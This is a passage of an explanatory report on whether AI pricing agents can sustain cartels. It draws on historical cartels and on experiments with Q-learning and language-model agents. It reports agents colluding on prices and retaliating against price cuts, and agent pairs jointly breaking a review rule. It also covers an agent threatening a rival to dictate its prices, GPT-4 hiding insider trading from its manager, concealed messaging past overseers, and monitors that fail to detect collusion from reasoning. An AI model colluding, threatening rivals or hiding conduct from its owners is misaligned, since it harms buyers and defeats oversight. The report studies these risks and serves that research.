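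The result did not hold in a simulated financial market, where traders with inside knowledge of an asset's value earn more jointly if they all trade less aggressively. Q-learning agents again came close to the cartel outcome, but when one cheated, the other did not react. Tran and Yu attribute this restraint in trading to a flaw in learning, in which random losses led the agents to avoid aggressive trades that would have been profitable on average.

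### What training taught small language models

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning. They varied the rival a model faced in training, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table gives the results for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. As in the earlier two-seller experiments, a unit costs 1, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

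| Rival in training | Price against its own copy | Response to a 10% cut | Runs that enforced high prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About 1.50 | None | None |
| A rival that copied its last price | 2.00 | None | 0 of 3 |
| A rival that kept cheating | 2.00 in seven of nine runs | Full match in those seven | 4 of 9 |
| The same cheat, with price wars forced into training | About 2.00 | Full match or more | 1 of 4 |

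A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned a fixed markup of 0.50 and did not respond to the rival's price. Because the rival never cut first, the model learned not to cut its own price but had no chance to learn how to respond to a rival's cut. When two such models competed, each behaved as if the other would punish a cut, though neither would have. Forcing one of them to cut its price by 10% raised its profit by 0.39 times the competitive profit for one period.

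The model learned from the habitual cheat to copy its rival's last price. That rule worked as punishment in four of the nine runs, though only narrowly in two of them. In three others, the copies matched the price cut, but it was still profitable. In the last two, the rule led the copies to drive each other's prices down to cost or below. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

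### Why copying a cut deters only large cuts

A calculation with the experiment's demand formula shows that copying a rival's price cut is a weak punishment. Suppose there are 100 potential customers and both sellers charge 2.00. Each then serves a third of the customers and earns 33.3. One seller cuts its price for one period, then returns to 2.00 just as the other copies the cut. In the simplest case, the two keep taking turns charging the low price. The last column shows the discount factor above which the original cut loses money.

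| Size of cut | Cheat's profit during the cut | Cheat's profit in the next period | Discount factor above which the cut loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, to 1.90 | 38.5 | 28.6 | None |
| 10%, to 1.80 | 42.1 | 23.7 | 0.91 |
| 20%, to 1.60 | 42.7 | 14.4 | 0.50 |

With a 10% cut, the cheat gains 8.8 in one period and loses 9.7 in the next, so it loses overall only if it gives the later loss enough weight. With a 5% cut, it gains 5.1 and loses 4.7, so it gains overall however patient it is. The smaller cut is profitable partly because 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so both sellers benefit when prices fall slightly. Tran and Yu's tests fit the calculation. In the runs trained this way, cuts of up to 5% were profitable, cuts of 20% were unprofitable, and cuts of 10% were close to the threshold.

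The calculation also shows why the models learned to copy a price cut. The seller that copies the cut earns 42.1 in that period instead of 33.3, because its rival has already gone back to 2.00. Unlike in a price war, the punisher profits from punishing. The models had learned to exploit a rival's cheating, and they deterred it only as a side effect.

### The price war that no language model found

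A harsher response would have earned the models more in training. The scripted cheat undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods. It stopped undercutting for ten periods if the model set a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheat's price. Such a price war cost the model 27% of one period's competitive profit. Over a training session of 16 periods, a model that always responded this way would have earned 15% more than one that never responded, and 5% more than one that matched the cuts.

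No language model learned unaided to answer a cheat with a price war. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already tries, and in each of the nine runs the model tried the price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat. Larger models did not seem more inclined to try it. Four untrained Qwen models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters tried it twice in 31,543 answers. Q-learning agents try every price, and 49 out of 50 found the price war, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models had. With roughly the same amount of experience, one in 50 found it.

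Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war, and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model began starting price wars itself, in 30% to 58% of its responses. But in three of the four, it mostly started them only in situations like those in its training. One of these models responded to a 20% price cut with a price war in period 3, but only followed the same cut in period 51. Its prompt included the period number, and no training session had lasted longer than 16 periods.

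These results suggest that a language model will not necessarily learn to fight price wars from experience of markets. But the models tested were small, and a much larger one could work out the benefits of a price war by reasoning, without first encountering one in training.

### GPT-5.2 retaliates

Tran and Yu tested nine prompted models in the pricing market without training them. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It responded to a 10% cut with a cut 1.01 times as large and kept its price down for several periods. The version whose goal was only current profit responded with a cut 0.45 times as large as the original and returned to its old price after one period.

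GPT-5.2 wrote the policy in its notes. One agent's rule for a competitor's price cut was "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)", and nine of the 16 agents ended with a rule of this kind. To test whether the model was just following its notes, Tran and Yu went back to a session with cartel-like prices, kept the notes and the price history, and changed the goal to current profit. The response fell from a full match to 0.40. The model had the same rule under both goals but fully matched the cut only when later profits mattered, which is good evidence that it was retaliating for a strategic reason.

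It is less clear that the retaliation made cheating unprofitable. In the two sessions with cartel-like prices, an agent forced to cut its price lost 0.28 times one period's competitive profit in one session and 0.41 times in the other. But the loss was 0.29 times when the agents cared only about current profit and no agent punished the cut, because the price-cutting agent's own later prices had changed too.

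The willingness to retaliate did not reliably produce a cartel. Besides the two cartel-like sessions, one settled above the monopoly price, one ended with the two agents charging very different prices, two settled at low prices, and two still had falling prices after 100 periods. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that matches every price cut can hold a high price once it has one, but matching cuts does not help it find that price.

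Eight sessions with one model from December 2025 are a narrow basis for conclusions about today's agents. Tran and Yu did not test the leading models of other developers, or any agent that uses tools. They also forced cuts lasting only one period, so an agent that ignores a single cut but punishes a persistent cheat would look harmless.

### Whether fear of retaliation keeps prices up

A cartel can hold without any actual punishment if every member expects cheating to be punished. Fish and colleagues found signs of this expectation in the plans their GPT-4 agents wrote. Of the 88,419 sentences in those plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Such sentences were more common with the prompt that produced higher prices.

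These are very few sentences, so the stronger evidence comes from the experiment in which Fish and colleagues planted a warning about price wars in an agent's notes and the agent then raised its price. The effect depended on the prompt. The warning raised prices by 0.058 in the sessions with lower prices and by only 0.020 in those with higher prices. Fish and colleagues interpret this to mean that agents in the high-price sessions were already inclined to avoid price wars without writing about them. Prices in those sessions may also have had less room to rise.

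The planted warnings show that fear raises prices somewhat. To examine whether the agents had reason to be afraid, Fish and colleagues measured how an agent's price followed its rival's price from the previous period. With the high-price prompt, when the rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower. With the other prompt, the effect was about a fifth as large. They consider this consistent with rewards and punishments.

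Tran and Yu's results make that reading doubtful. They ran a smaller OpenAI model under the same conditions and told it to care only about current profit, and it followed its rival's past prices twice as closely as GPT-4 had. Sellers that compete normally also follow each other's prices, so the pattern alone does not show whether a seller is competing or punishing. In Garra's repetition with a DeepSeek model, reported in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, the agents reacted more strongly to their rivals with the prompt that led to lower prices. One would expect the opposite if retaliation were keeping prices high.

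What agents write about retaliation is also a poor guide to whether they retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate. Open models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. In Lee's markets with four sellers, the DeepSeek agents wrote about price wars in 53% of periods, yet once the market had settled, they lowered their price after only 31% of new undercuts. GPT agents did so after 30%, Gemini agents after 22% and Claude agents after 18%. Lee counted undercuts as small as one cent, and some were hardly worth answering, but all the agents except GPT had responded more often in the first 30 periods.

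Fear of a price war may therefore keep some prices high even when no seller would punish a cut. The models' training text contains many warnings about price wars, and an agent that has learned from them may never try a cut, and so never learn that it would have been profitable. Tran and Yu's pairs that held a price of 2.00 without being willing to punish each other were in that position. Such an arrangement would need no enforcement, but it would last only until a seller tried a lower price.

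### Paying to punish when others could do it

All of Tran and Yu's pricing tests involved two sellers, so only the victim of a price cut could respond. With more sellers, each victim would prefer that another did the punishing. In Lee's market, four sellers at the monopoly price earn 0.20 each. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the other three earn 0.08 each. All three would benefit if the cheat returned to the monopoly price, whichever of them had paid for the price war.

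Economists study this problem with games in which players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to reduce the earnings of those who contributed nothing. People often pay, even when they gain nothing from it. Li and Shirado (2025), whom Tran and Yu cite, found that language models punish less when they reason. In another 2025 experiment, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let language-model agents spend their own money to penalise or reward other members of their group. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models had trouble sustaining cooperation, while some models without built-in reasoning managed it.

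Although these games did not involve prices, their results fit those from the pricing market if reasoning agents punish when it serves their own interests. Matching a rival's price cut costs little and can be profitable, and GPT-5.2 did it. A large cartel would also need somebody to pay to discipline cheats for the benefit of the whole group, which a self-interested agent might not do.

### Threatening, retaliating and deterring

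Threatening a rival with retaliation is *not shown*. Tran and Yu let pairs of small models message each other in the financial market. Between 79% and 84% of one model's messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat to respond if the other traded too much. Stronger models have had more opportunity to make threats in Vending-Bench Arena, but Sol sent its demand for a fine there to the simulated management, which was more like reporting a problem to an authority than threatening a rival. The lack of threats is weak evidence that models can't make them, since any capable model could write one.

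Matching a visible price cut in retaliation is *shown unprompted*, by Q-learning agents and by GPT-5.2. For language models, fighting a costly price war is *shown only when specially trained*.

Deterrence further requires that a seller keep its price up because cheating would be unprofitable. Deterrence is *shown unprompted* for pairs of Q-learning agents in the pricing market. For language-model agents, it is *shown only when instructed or specially trained*. The grade for GPT-5.2 could rise if further tests separated the losses its retaliation causes the cheat from those caused by the cheat's own later mistakes.

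In the experiments, each seller set one price for all its customers, so none could use the targeted punishment that human cartels preferred. An agent with ordinary business tools could offer discounts only to a rival's customers, as the gas suppliers' lists would have allowed. An agent that also supplied its competitors, as Opus 5 did in the Arena, could stop selling to one that cheated. Both methods would cost the agent much less than a price war, but neither has been tested in a controlled experiment.

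## Holding the group together when staff, members or rivals change

People who had never joined a cartel could also undermine it. Sales staff often knew nothing about the agreement and kept offering discounts, while high prices attracted outside producers.

### Staff who did not know about the agreement

In the 1990s the heads of the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's agreed on a fixed scale of commissions for sellers. Their employees, who were used to giving discounts and sometimes waived the commission, had to stop without knowing why. According to Harrington, people at Sotheby's in Amsterdam feared losing business to other auction houses, but headquarters rejected a proposal to adapt the commissions and told them to follow instructions.

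Fixing the commission also encouraged staff to compete in other ways. A Christie's officer predicted that department heads would try to win clients by overestimating what their property would fetch, which would make the firm's guarantees and loans riskier. The officer suggested requiring three signatures on any estimate above a certain amount.

The isostatic graphite producers, who often quarrelled over price cuts, brought their salesmen into the cartel's meetings. This made clear to the salesmen that they had to follow the agreed prices, but it also created more witnesses. ADM, which reportedly fired its best lysine salesman for quoting a low price, preferred not to tell its sales force about the cartel. Michael Andreas feared that a salesman might move to another company and report ADM's executives.

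An eager salesman could also make his employer appear to be cheating. In the industrial gases cartel, some offers below the agreed price may have been retaliation, and others may have come from salesmen who didn't know they shouldn't undercut it. The risk was greatest while members were raising their prices one after another, so each told its staff not to pursue the others' customers during that period.

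### Sellers outside the cartel

Outside producers were harder to control because no member employed them. In 1993 Roche and BASF, which shared the market for vitamin B2, realised that the American producer Coors had more capacity than they had thought. They agreed that Roche would contract to buy 115 tonnes from Coors, half of Coors's capacity, and that BASF would take 43 tonnes of this from Roche. This split the burden roughly in line with their 62:38 quotas.

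Tolerating a small outsider can cost the members less than a price war, but a large outsider can make the price war cheaper. In the earlier ten-customer market, where the agreed price is 90 and each unit costs 50, the members earn 400 in total. An outsider that can supply two customers can take them by charging slightly less than 90, which costs the members 80. Buying the outsider's output at that price costs them about the same but lets them control where the product goes and at what price. A price war that cut the price to 60 would cost them 300 even if they kept every customer. If the outsider can supply eight customers, tolerating it or buying its output costs 320, which is more than the price war.

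Other cartels tried to drive outsiders away. The carbon products cartel agreed in 1992 to sell no graphite to EKL, an East German firm that cut carbon blocks into finished products, and to undercut it with every customer. SGL took over EKL in 1997. The makers of district heating pipes hired key employees away from Powerpipe, a Swedish company that had refused to join them, and told it to leave the German market. When Powerpipe won a large German contract anyway, they organised a boycott of its customers and suppliers. Powerpipe complained to the European Commission, so the cartel's attempt to exclude it gave the authorities a well-informed witness.

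Neither approach worked against the Chinese producers of citric acid and vitamin C. The citric acid cartel's share of world output fell from 70% to 52% between 1992 and 1994. Its members drew up a "Serbia list" of customers to win back with low prices, but the plan failed and they began accusing one another of cheating.

In the vitamin C cartel, Roche wanted to cut supply to protect the price, while the Japanese producer Takeda proposed buying the Chinese producers' output. The others rejected Takeda's idea, and the members agreed to cut their quotas by a little over 2%. Takeda cut its sales only after the others threatened to end the cartel. Chinese supply kept growing. By 1995 the price had fallen by about a third, and the cartel collapsed that year or the next.

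### An agent's owner can replace it

A firm whose AI agent sets every price has no sales staff to stop from undercutting the cartel, because the same agent chooses the price and charges it. The agent can also control delivery charges, credit terms and other extras that staff might use to compete. The firm would face this problem again if it used separate agents for different customers and only one of them knew about the arrangement.

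An agent's owner can disrupt the cartel without knowing it exists. A manager may clear the agent's memory, retrain it, change its instructions or install a newer model, perhaps just to save money. The rival agents must then deal with what is effectively a new agent, and whether the cartel survives depends on what they have learned and what the new agent can find out.

### Q-learning agents and a new rival

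Q-learning agents that have learned to collude do so very little at first when their rivals change. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues took agents that had learned to collude in separate markets, paired them with new rivals and let them continue learning. Their profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The recovery still took tens of thousands of periods, which would be decades if the agents set one price a day.

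A firm might instead train its agent in advance and stop the learning before using it. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) tested agents with their learning switched off. The agents priced competitively on average against an unfamiliar rival, and running the market for longer did not restore collusion.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this test with agents from 1,024 pairs. They used an index based on prices instead of profits, with 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.669 for the original pairs and 0.134 for agents with new partners. Even when both agents had settled on the same price with their old partners, it reached only 0.138.

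These results follow from how the agents learn. Each agent can choose among 15 prices, and its table gives a response to each of the 225 possible pairs of last-period prices. In 914 of the 1,024 markets, the original partners returned to the same price or cycle of prices from any of the 225 pairs. But as they experimented less, they rarely saw pairs far from their usual ones, so much of each table was poorly trained. With a new partner, an agent encounters pairs from that part of its table.

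The same experiment also weakens the evidence that Q-learning agents deter cheating. As in earlier tests, a price cut lasting one period lost money in 92% of pairs. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against each partner's fixed strategy, and it would have raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The agents' punishments therefore deterred a brief price cut but often failed to deter a well-planned series of cuts.

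Eschenbaum and colleagues found one way for collusion to continue when an agent's partner changes. Agents that could see only their own last price earned almost the same profits with new partners as with the ones they had trained with, and in some markets those profits were high. These agents cannot punish a rival's price cut because they cannot see it. If firms agreed to build their software this way, the agents would be colluding with human help.

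### Language-model agents that learned to ignore a rule

Language models may be better at dealing with strangers because they don't need to learn a response to every situation from scratch. The best evidence is Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which uses a task that Shi and colleagues designed earlier that year. They found that agents jointly broke the task's rule in 94% of runs across ten models.

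The task involves reviewing code rather than setting prices. In each episode, two agents called Alice and Bob each check a different piece of code and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange evidence and accept or reject each other's work. The rule requires each agent to base its verdict on its partner's complete log, a record of every tool the partner used. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent can send only two messages of up to 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject its partner's work.

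However, an agent usually scores higher by accepting a short summary than by rejecting it, because most of the work is sound. An agent earns 10 points for judging its partner's work correctly and another 10 if the partner judges the agent's work correctly. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept.

Cahyono ran the task with GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono then continued copies of each history under different conditions, usually for five more episodes, using 15 histories for each model. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

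| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a 10-point penalty and an audit message for accepting without the log | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
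| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to sustain it. The notice that rewards had ended barely affected DeepSeek and Gemini, and it lowered GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate in only eight of the 15 histories. The result may depend on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, only one episode in 25 was collusive after the same notice, although that test used just five histories.

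### When one of the two agents is new

To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact. After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so the pair never colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference.

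When a new agent joined an experienced one and the reward continued, collusion often returned. Within five episodes, both agents had again accepted at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with two of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and four of 15. The experienced agent made no measurable difference for DeepSeek, because two new DeepSeek agents colluded within five episodes in every run. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the two agents were different models.

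The runs with a continuing reward are closer to a cartel's situation, since high prices remain profitable after a firm replaces its agent. The task is still much easier than running a cartel, because an agent gains by accepting sound work whatever its partner does and so has no temptation like a cartel member's to undercut. The experiment is good evidence that a profitable habit can survive a change of partner, but a cartel also needs each member to give up an immediate gain.

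### Erasing memory and removing the cause

When the reward had stopped, wiping both the record of past messages and the agents' private reflections ended collusion in every history. Deleting only the messages stopped GPT-6-Luna from colluding and reduced Gemini's collusion rate to 45%, but DeepSeek's stayed at 100%. Deleting only the reflections had little effect on any of them.

The length of an agent's memory also mattered. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five. Agents with a full memory stayed at 72%. An owner who regularly deletes old records might therefore end this collusion without knowing it existed.

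Cahyono also removed the cause of the collusion by letting the agents send complete logs, and made Bob's work faulty to see whether Alice would still accept it. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek never accepted it, and Gemini did in two of 45 cases. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it. Allowing complete logs worked because the agents had been breaking a rule they could not follow. In a cartel the cause is the extra profit from high prices, which an owner cannot remove so easily.

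An owner can, however, change the agent's goal. When Tran and Yu told GPT-5.2 to consider only current profit but left its notes in place, it no longer fully matched price cuts. But in Cahyono's task, deleting the instruction to maximise reward had no effect on GPT-6-Luna once the reward had stopped. New instructions may therefore be enough to make an agent drop a strategy, but not enough to stop behaviour that has become a habit.

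Cahyono tried to repeat the experiment with prices, but both pilot studies were inconclusive. In the first, pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers used the pricing market and prompt from Fish and colleagues' experiment. Three of the five pairs settled on prices in a range around the monopoly price. When a new agent replaced one seller, both prices were in that range in only nine of 30 periods, because new agents started with even higher prices, not because they competed.

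In the second pilot, an auction, sellers could see past trades. Sellers with wiped memories read the public record and continued at the last price. Most of these prices were close to the competitive level, so the pilot is not evidence that a cartel survived. But it suggests that a high price may persist after an agent is reset if the agent can look up past prices.

### Whether agents can deal with an entrant

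No experiment shows AI agents buying out, excluding or absorbing a seller that arrives after they have begun to collude. In the closest test of absorption, Calvano and colleagues added a Q-learning seller that entered and left the market at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods. The profit index fell below 0.6, and cheating often became profitable. This hurt collusion more than any other change they made to the market, though prices remained well above the competitive level. However, the added seller was not a true newcomer, because it had learned alongside the others from the start.

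Other experiments used rivals that could hardly have joined a cartel. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* describes adding a third seller that picks random prices around the competitive level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a language-model agent facing a Q-learning rival first held its price at 1.55, reasoning that stable pricing would encourage cooperation. When the rival kept changing its price, the agent began undercutting it. Both sellers were in the market from the start, but an established cartel might react similarly to an entrant that ignores its signals.

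Agents in Vending-Bench Arena have tried to control existing rivals. Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 planned to make one a dependent customer. The online note *Andon Labs* reports that an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. The tests of punishment produced no such threats, so this case alone raises the grade for threatening a rival to *shown unprompted*.

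The same tactic could work against a newcomer that needed supplies, much as the carbon producers tried to cut off EKL's graphite. An agent with a purchasing budget could also buy a small entrant's stock, and an agent with email could invite the entrant to join a price floor. But all competitors in the Arena start at the same time, so the agents never face an entrant. Responding to outside sellers is *not shown*, because nobody has properly tested it.

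Controlling sales staff needs no grade where one agent sets every price. The equivalent task for AI agents is to restore collusion after an owner replaces one of them. This is *shown unprompted* for Q-learning agents that keep learning, although they take a long time. It is also *shown unprompted* for language-model agents in Cahyono's checking task, as long as the reward lasts. It is *not shown* for language-model agents that set prices.

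## Staying hidden

The zinc phosphate producers knew that Teknos, the customer they took turns supplying, might grow suspicious of a regular rotation, so they varied the order. At one stage SNCZ was the designated supplier three times in a row. Harrington recounts that Terrance Wilson of ADM talked the lysine producers out of assigning customers permanently, because refusing to sell to one another's customers would have looked too obvious.

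Executives of competing firms also need a reason to be in the same place, and trade associations often provided one. The carbonless paper producers planned their cartel under cover of their association's meetings. The choline chloride producers usually met just before or after meetings of the European Chemical Industry Council, and the citric acid producers met the evening before their own association's general assembly. The citric acid association also gave the cartel data, because it collected members' sales figures every month and shared them. In April 1992, Wilson began pushing for a lysine association on the same model. The lysine producers later met in the United States, despite its strict antitrust law, because a poultry conference gave them an excuse.

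### Codes that caused confusion

Secrecy made it harder for cartel members to understand one another. *Strong by concealment* (Jaspers, 2019) draws on the files of 14 cartels that the Dutch competition authority fined between October 2007 and January 2012, and on interviews with the officials who handled the cases. The cartels had eight members on average and lasted about five years.

To avoid detection, cartel members have met in hotels and restaurants instead of their own offices, and some have communicated only by telephone or in person. Some have disguised compensation as discounts on supplies or used false invoices. In one recorded telephone call, a bid-rigger told his partner that he would rather discuss a tender in private.

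Members of another bid-rigging cartel tried to protect themselves by using code names in their faxes for their customers, which were municipalities. When one firm reported offers to "R in NB" and "R in ZH", the others weren't sure which places it meant, and the 12 faxes they exchanged to sort it out created more evidence.

Other cartels kept client lists, turnover figures and minutes. When officials raided a cartel that had divided up the market, they saw maps of the division on the desks of the sales staff, who needed to know which callers they could accept as customers. Jaspers concludes that members usually put clear communication ahead of secrecy. The sample probably exaggerates this, because Jaspers chose cases with substantial written proof, which made cartels that wrote little down less likely to be included.

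Jaspers thinks the cartels' surroundings protected them more than their own precautions did. Industry associations or similar bodies played an important part in almost every case. Most cartels were a "public secret" that many people inside and outside the firms knew about, or could have known about, but did not report to the authorities.

### How cartels come to light

Leniency programmes give cartel members a reason to confess, because the first member to confess and provide evidence typically escapes its fine, while later ones get smaller reductions. Suppose a member expects to earn another 20 from the cartel and would pay a fine of 100 if the authorities discovered it. If the chance of discovery is 10%, staying silent is worth 20 − 10 = 10, while confessing is worth 0. But if the member suspects that a partner might confess, and this raises the chance of a fine to 25%, staying silent is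 worth 20 − 25 = −5. The member should then confess first, even if its suspicion is wrong.

A cartel member that confesses can gain a lot from leniency. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites the European truck cartel, which the German manufacturer MAN revealed, avoiding a fine of around €1.2 billion. The cartel had lasted 14 years by then, so leniency does not guarantee a quick confession.

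Confessions start many cartel cases. They started all three British cases in 2025 and two of the European Commission's three, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*. The firm's *Antitrust enforcement report* (2026) covers a wider group of enforcement actions in 2025, which seems to include cases other than cartels. Of these, 32% began with complaints, 25% on the authorities' own initiative, 11% with leniency applicants and 3% with whistleblowers. The origin of the other 29% is unknown. The whistleblowers' share is very small if cartels are often public secrets.

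Authorities received 383 leniency applications in 2023, the most since 2016, according to the OECD (2025). In another OECD comparison, which excludes applications in the United States, there were fewer in 2022–2024 than in 2015–2017, so the recent rise may only have reversed part of an earlier fall. These figures cover only cartels that somebody reported or found, so they cannot be used to count those that stayed hidden.

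### Logs and penalties

An AI agent works through email and other software, so it cannot meet a competitor privately in a hotel room. Its owner can usually log every message and action. This log could be more complete than the FBI's tapes of the lysine cartel, because an informant chose what to record on those tapes.

Somebody still has to read the log. Idowu and colleagues point out that thousands of agents may interact millions of times a day, far more than people can review. Software can help, but it is not yet good at tracing what went wrong. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%. The owner has the easiest access to the log but also profits from the high prices, and so may not be eager to search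 it.

An agent cannot go to prison either, and its owner can easily reset or replace it, so Idowu and colleagues doubt that the threat of future punishment would deter it much. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a test of warnings and fines. Two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for 300 periods, in 20 runs for each condition. When told only to maximise profit, they reached a profit index of 0.44. The index was 0.28 when the experimenters told the agents that their behaviour would be monitored, but still 0.44 when they said that the agents' thoughts would be monitored. When another copy of the model acted as a warden and imposed fines, the index was 0.39. With so few runs, all these differences could be due to chance. Stronger models may also behave differently, since GPT-5.4 responded better to instructions not to collude.

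Penalties seem to work better when they are part of the score an agent learns from. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues, who penalised Q-learning agents for charging more than the market average. As the penalty rose, collusion fell almost to zero. A developer could train agents this way, but a court's fine against the firm does not automatically enter the agent's score.

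### Whether one agent would report another

A company confesses to save money. An agent has no such motive unless its training or instructions provide one, and there is little evidence on whether agents would confess. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes two benchmarks, SnitchBench and WhistleBench, that test whether agents report serious wrongdoing they come across during a task. An agent in a cartel would be in a different position, because reporting the cartel would mean giving up its own profit and exposing itself.

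The Vending-Bench Arena games offer a little evidence about agents in that position. Opus 5 chose not to report Sol. Sol did complain about Opus 5, but over a matched price cut, and was not trying to expose the agreement they had both joined.

Some researchers want to make reporting more likely. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes paying them to do so. Every agent would put down a deposit before joining a system, and an agent that reported its partners would put down a second one. If the report were valid, the partners would lose their deposits and the reporter would get its money back with a reward. If it were false, the reporter would lose the second deposit.

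Rewarding agents for reporting collusion has two weaknesses, according to Idowu and colleagues. Agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An agent that learned by trial and error to keep its price high may also have no internal concept of collusion, and so be unable to report it.

A 2023 proposal by Banerjee, also described by Idowu and colleagues, avoids the second problem by rewarding a price cut instead of a confession. An authority promises to top up the revenue of the first agent to cut its price, but only if the others respond by cutting theirs. In the earlier two-seller example, a seller that cheated earned 100 once and nothing afterwards. If the authority restored its profit to the usual 50 in every later period, cheating would be more profitable than colluding, however patient the seller was. Both sellers should therefore cut their prices immediately,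 and in theory the authority never has to pay. In practice, it would have to distinguish a punishment from an ordinary competitive response, which is difficult even in experiments.

### What an agent's reasoning gives away

Tacit collusion leaves no messages to find, but many language models write out their reasoning before they choose a price, and an investigator could search that reasoning for evidence of intent. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) examined how far such reasoning can be trusted. They ran nine models in the usual two-seller market and eight of them in a three-seller market. Each model played only against copies of itself.

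They checked the reasoning in two ways. First, they compared the causes an agent named with statistical patterns in the market. If an agent writes that its rival's price affects its own, the rival's past prices should help to predict the agent's next price. Second, they classified both the agent's reasoning and its actual price in each period as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and measured the gap between the two sets of labels. The last two columns of the table come from the two-seller markets, and both measures run from 0 to 1.

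| Model | Profit index, two sellers | Profit index, three sellers | Match between stated and actual causes | Gap between stated and actual intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

According to Lee and Park, Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and openly stated its intent to cooperate, although its account of what drove prices was among the least accurate. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account but still kept prices above the competitive level, so an auditor looking for agents that misdescribe their own behaviour would have had little reason to investigate it. Across the nine models, collusion had no clear relationship with the accuracy of the reasoning.

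The measure of intent is crude because it counts a price as cooperative only if it is higher than the rival's last price, so two sellers that both hold the monopoly price count as neutral. Lee and Park also did not test whether a reader could identify the colluding agents, and Sonnet's open statements might well have revealed the collusion.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals collusion. The experimenters adjusted the small DeepSeek model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive, then asked a language model to judge its reasoning. The profit index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but the judge's average estimate of the probability of collusion stayed between 32% and 34%. When the experimenters repeated the test with seven models as judges, none of their judgments tracked the change. This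 kind of adjustment is artificial and may separate a model's reasoning from its behaviour more than ordinary use does. Even so, an investigator who relied on the reasoning in this test would have missed a change from competition to strong collusion.

Lee and Park recommend testing prices as well, and checking how an agent responds to hypothetical moves by a competitor. Tran and Yu ran a test of this sort when they forced one agent to cut its price. This test doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

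### Hiding collusion and escaping notice

The DeepSeek agents may not have been hiding anything. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* attributes the judges' failure to the model's reasoning, which was never a reliable guide to its decisions, and not to agents disguising their intent. To hide collusion, an agent has to recognise that it has something to conceal and act to conceal it.

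Agents have hidden other kinds of misconduct. Ren and colleagues describe an older experiment in which GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure. In most runs the model traded on inside information, and it generally kept this from its manager. Hiding misconduct from an owner is therefore *shown unprompted*, though not for price-fixing. Research cited by Idowu and colleagues also found that language models can exchange concealed messages without an overseer detecting them.

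Hiding a cartel is *not shown*. Claude Fable 5 came closest when it reasoned that a price agreement could pass as "market stabilization", but it was not shown using that excuse to deceive an owner or investigator.

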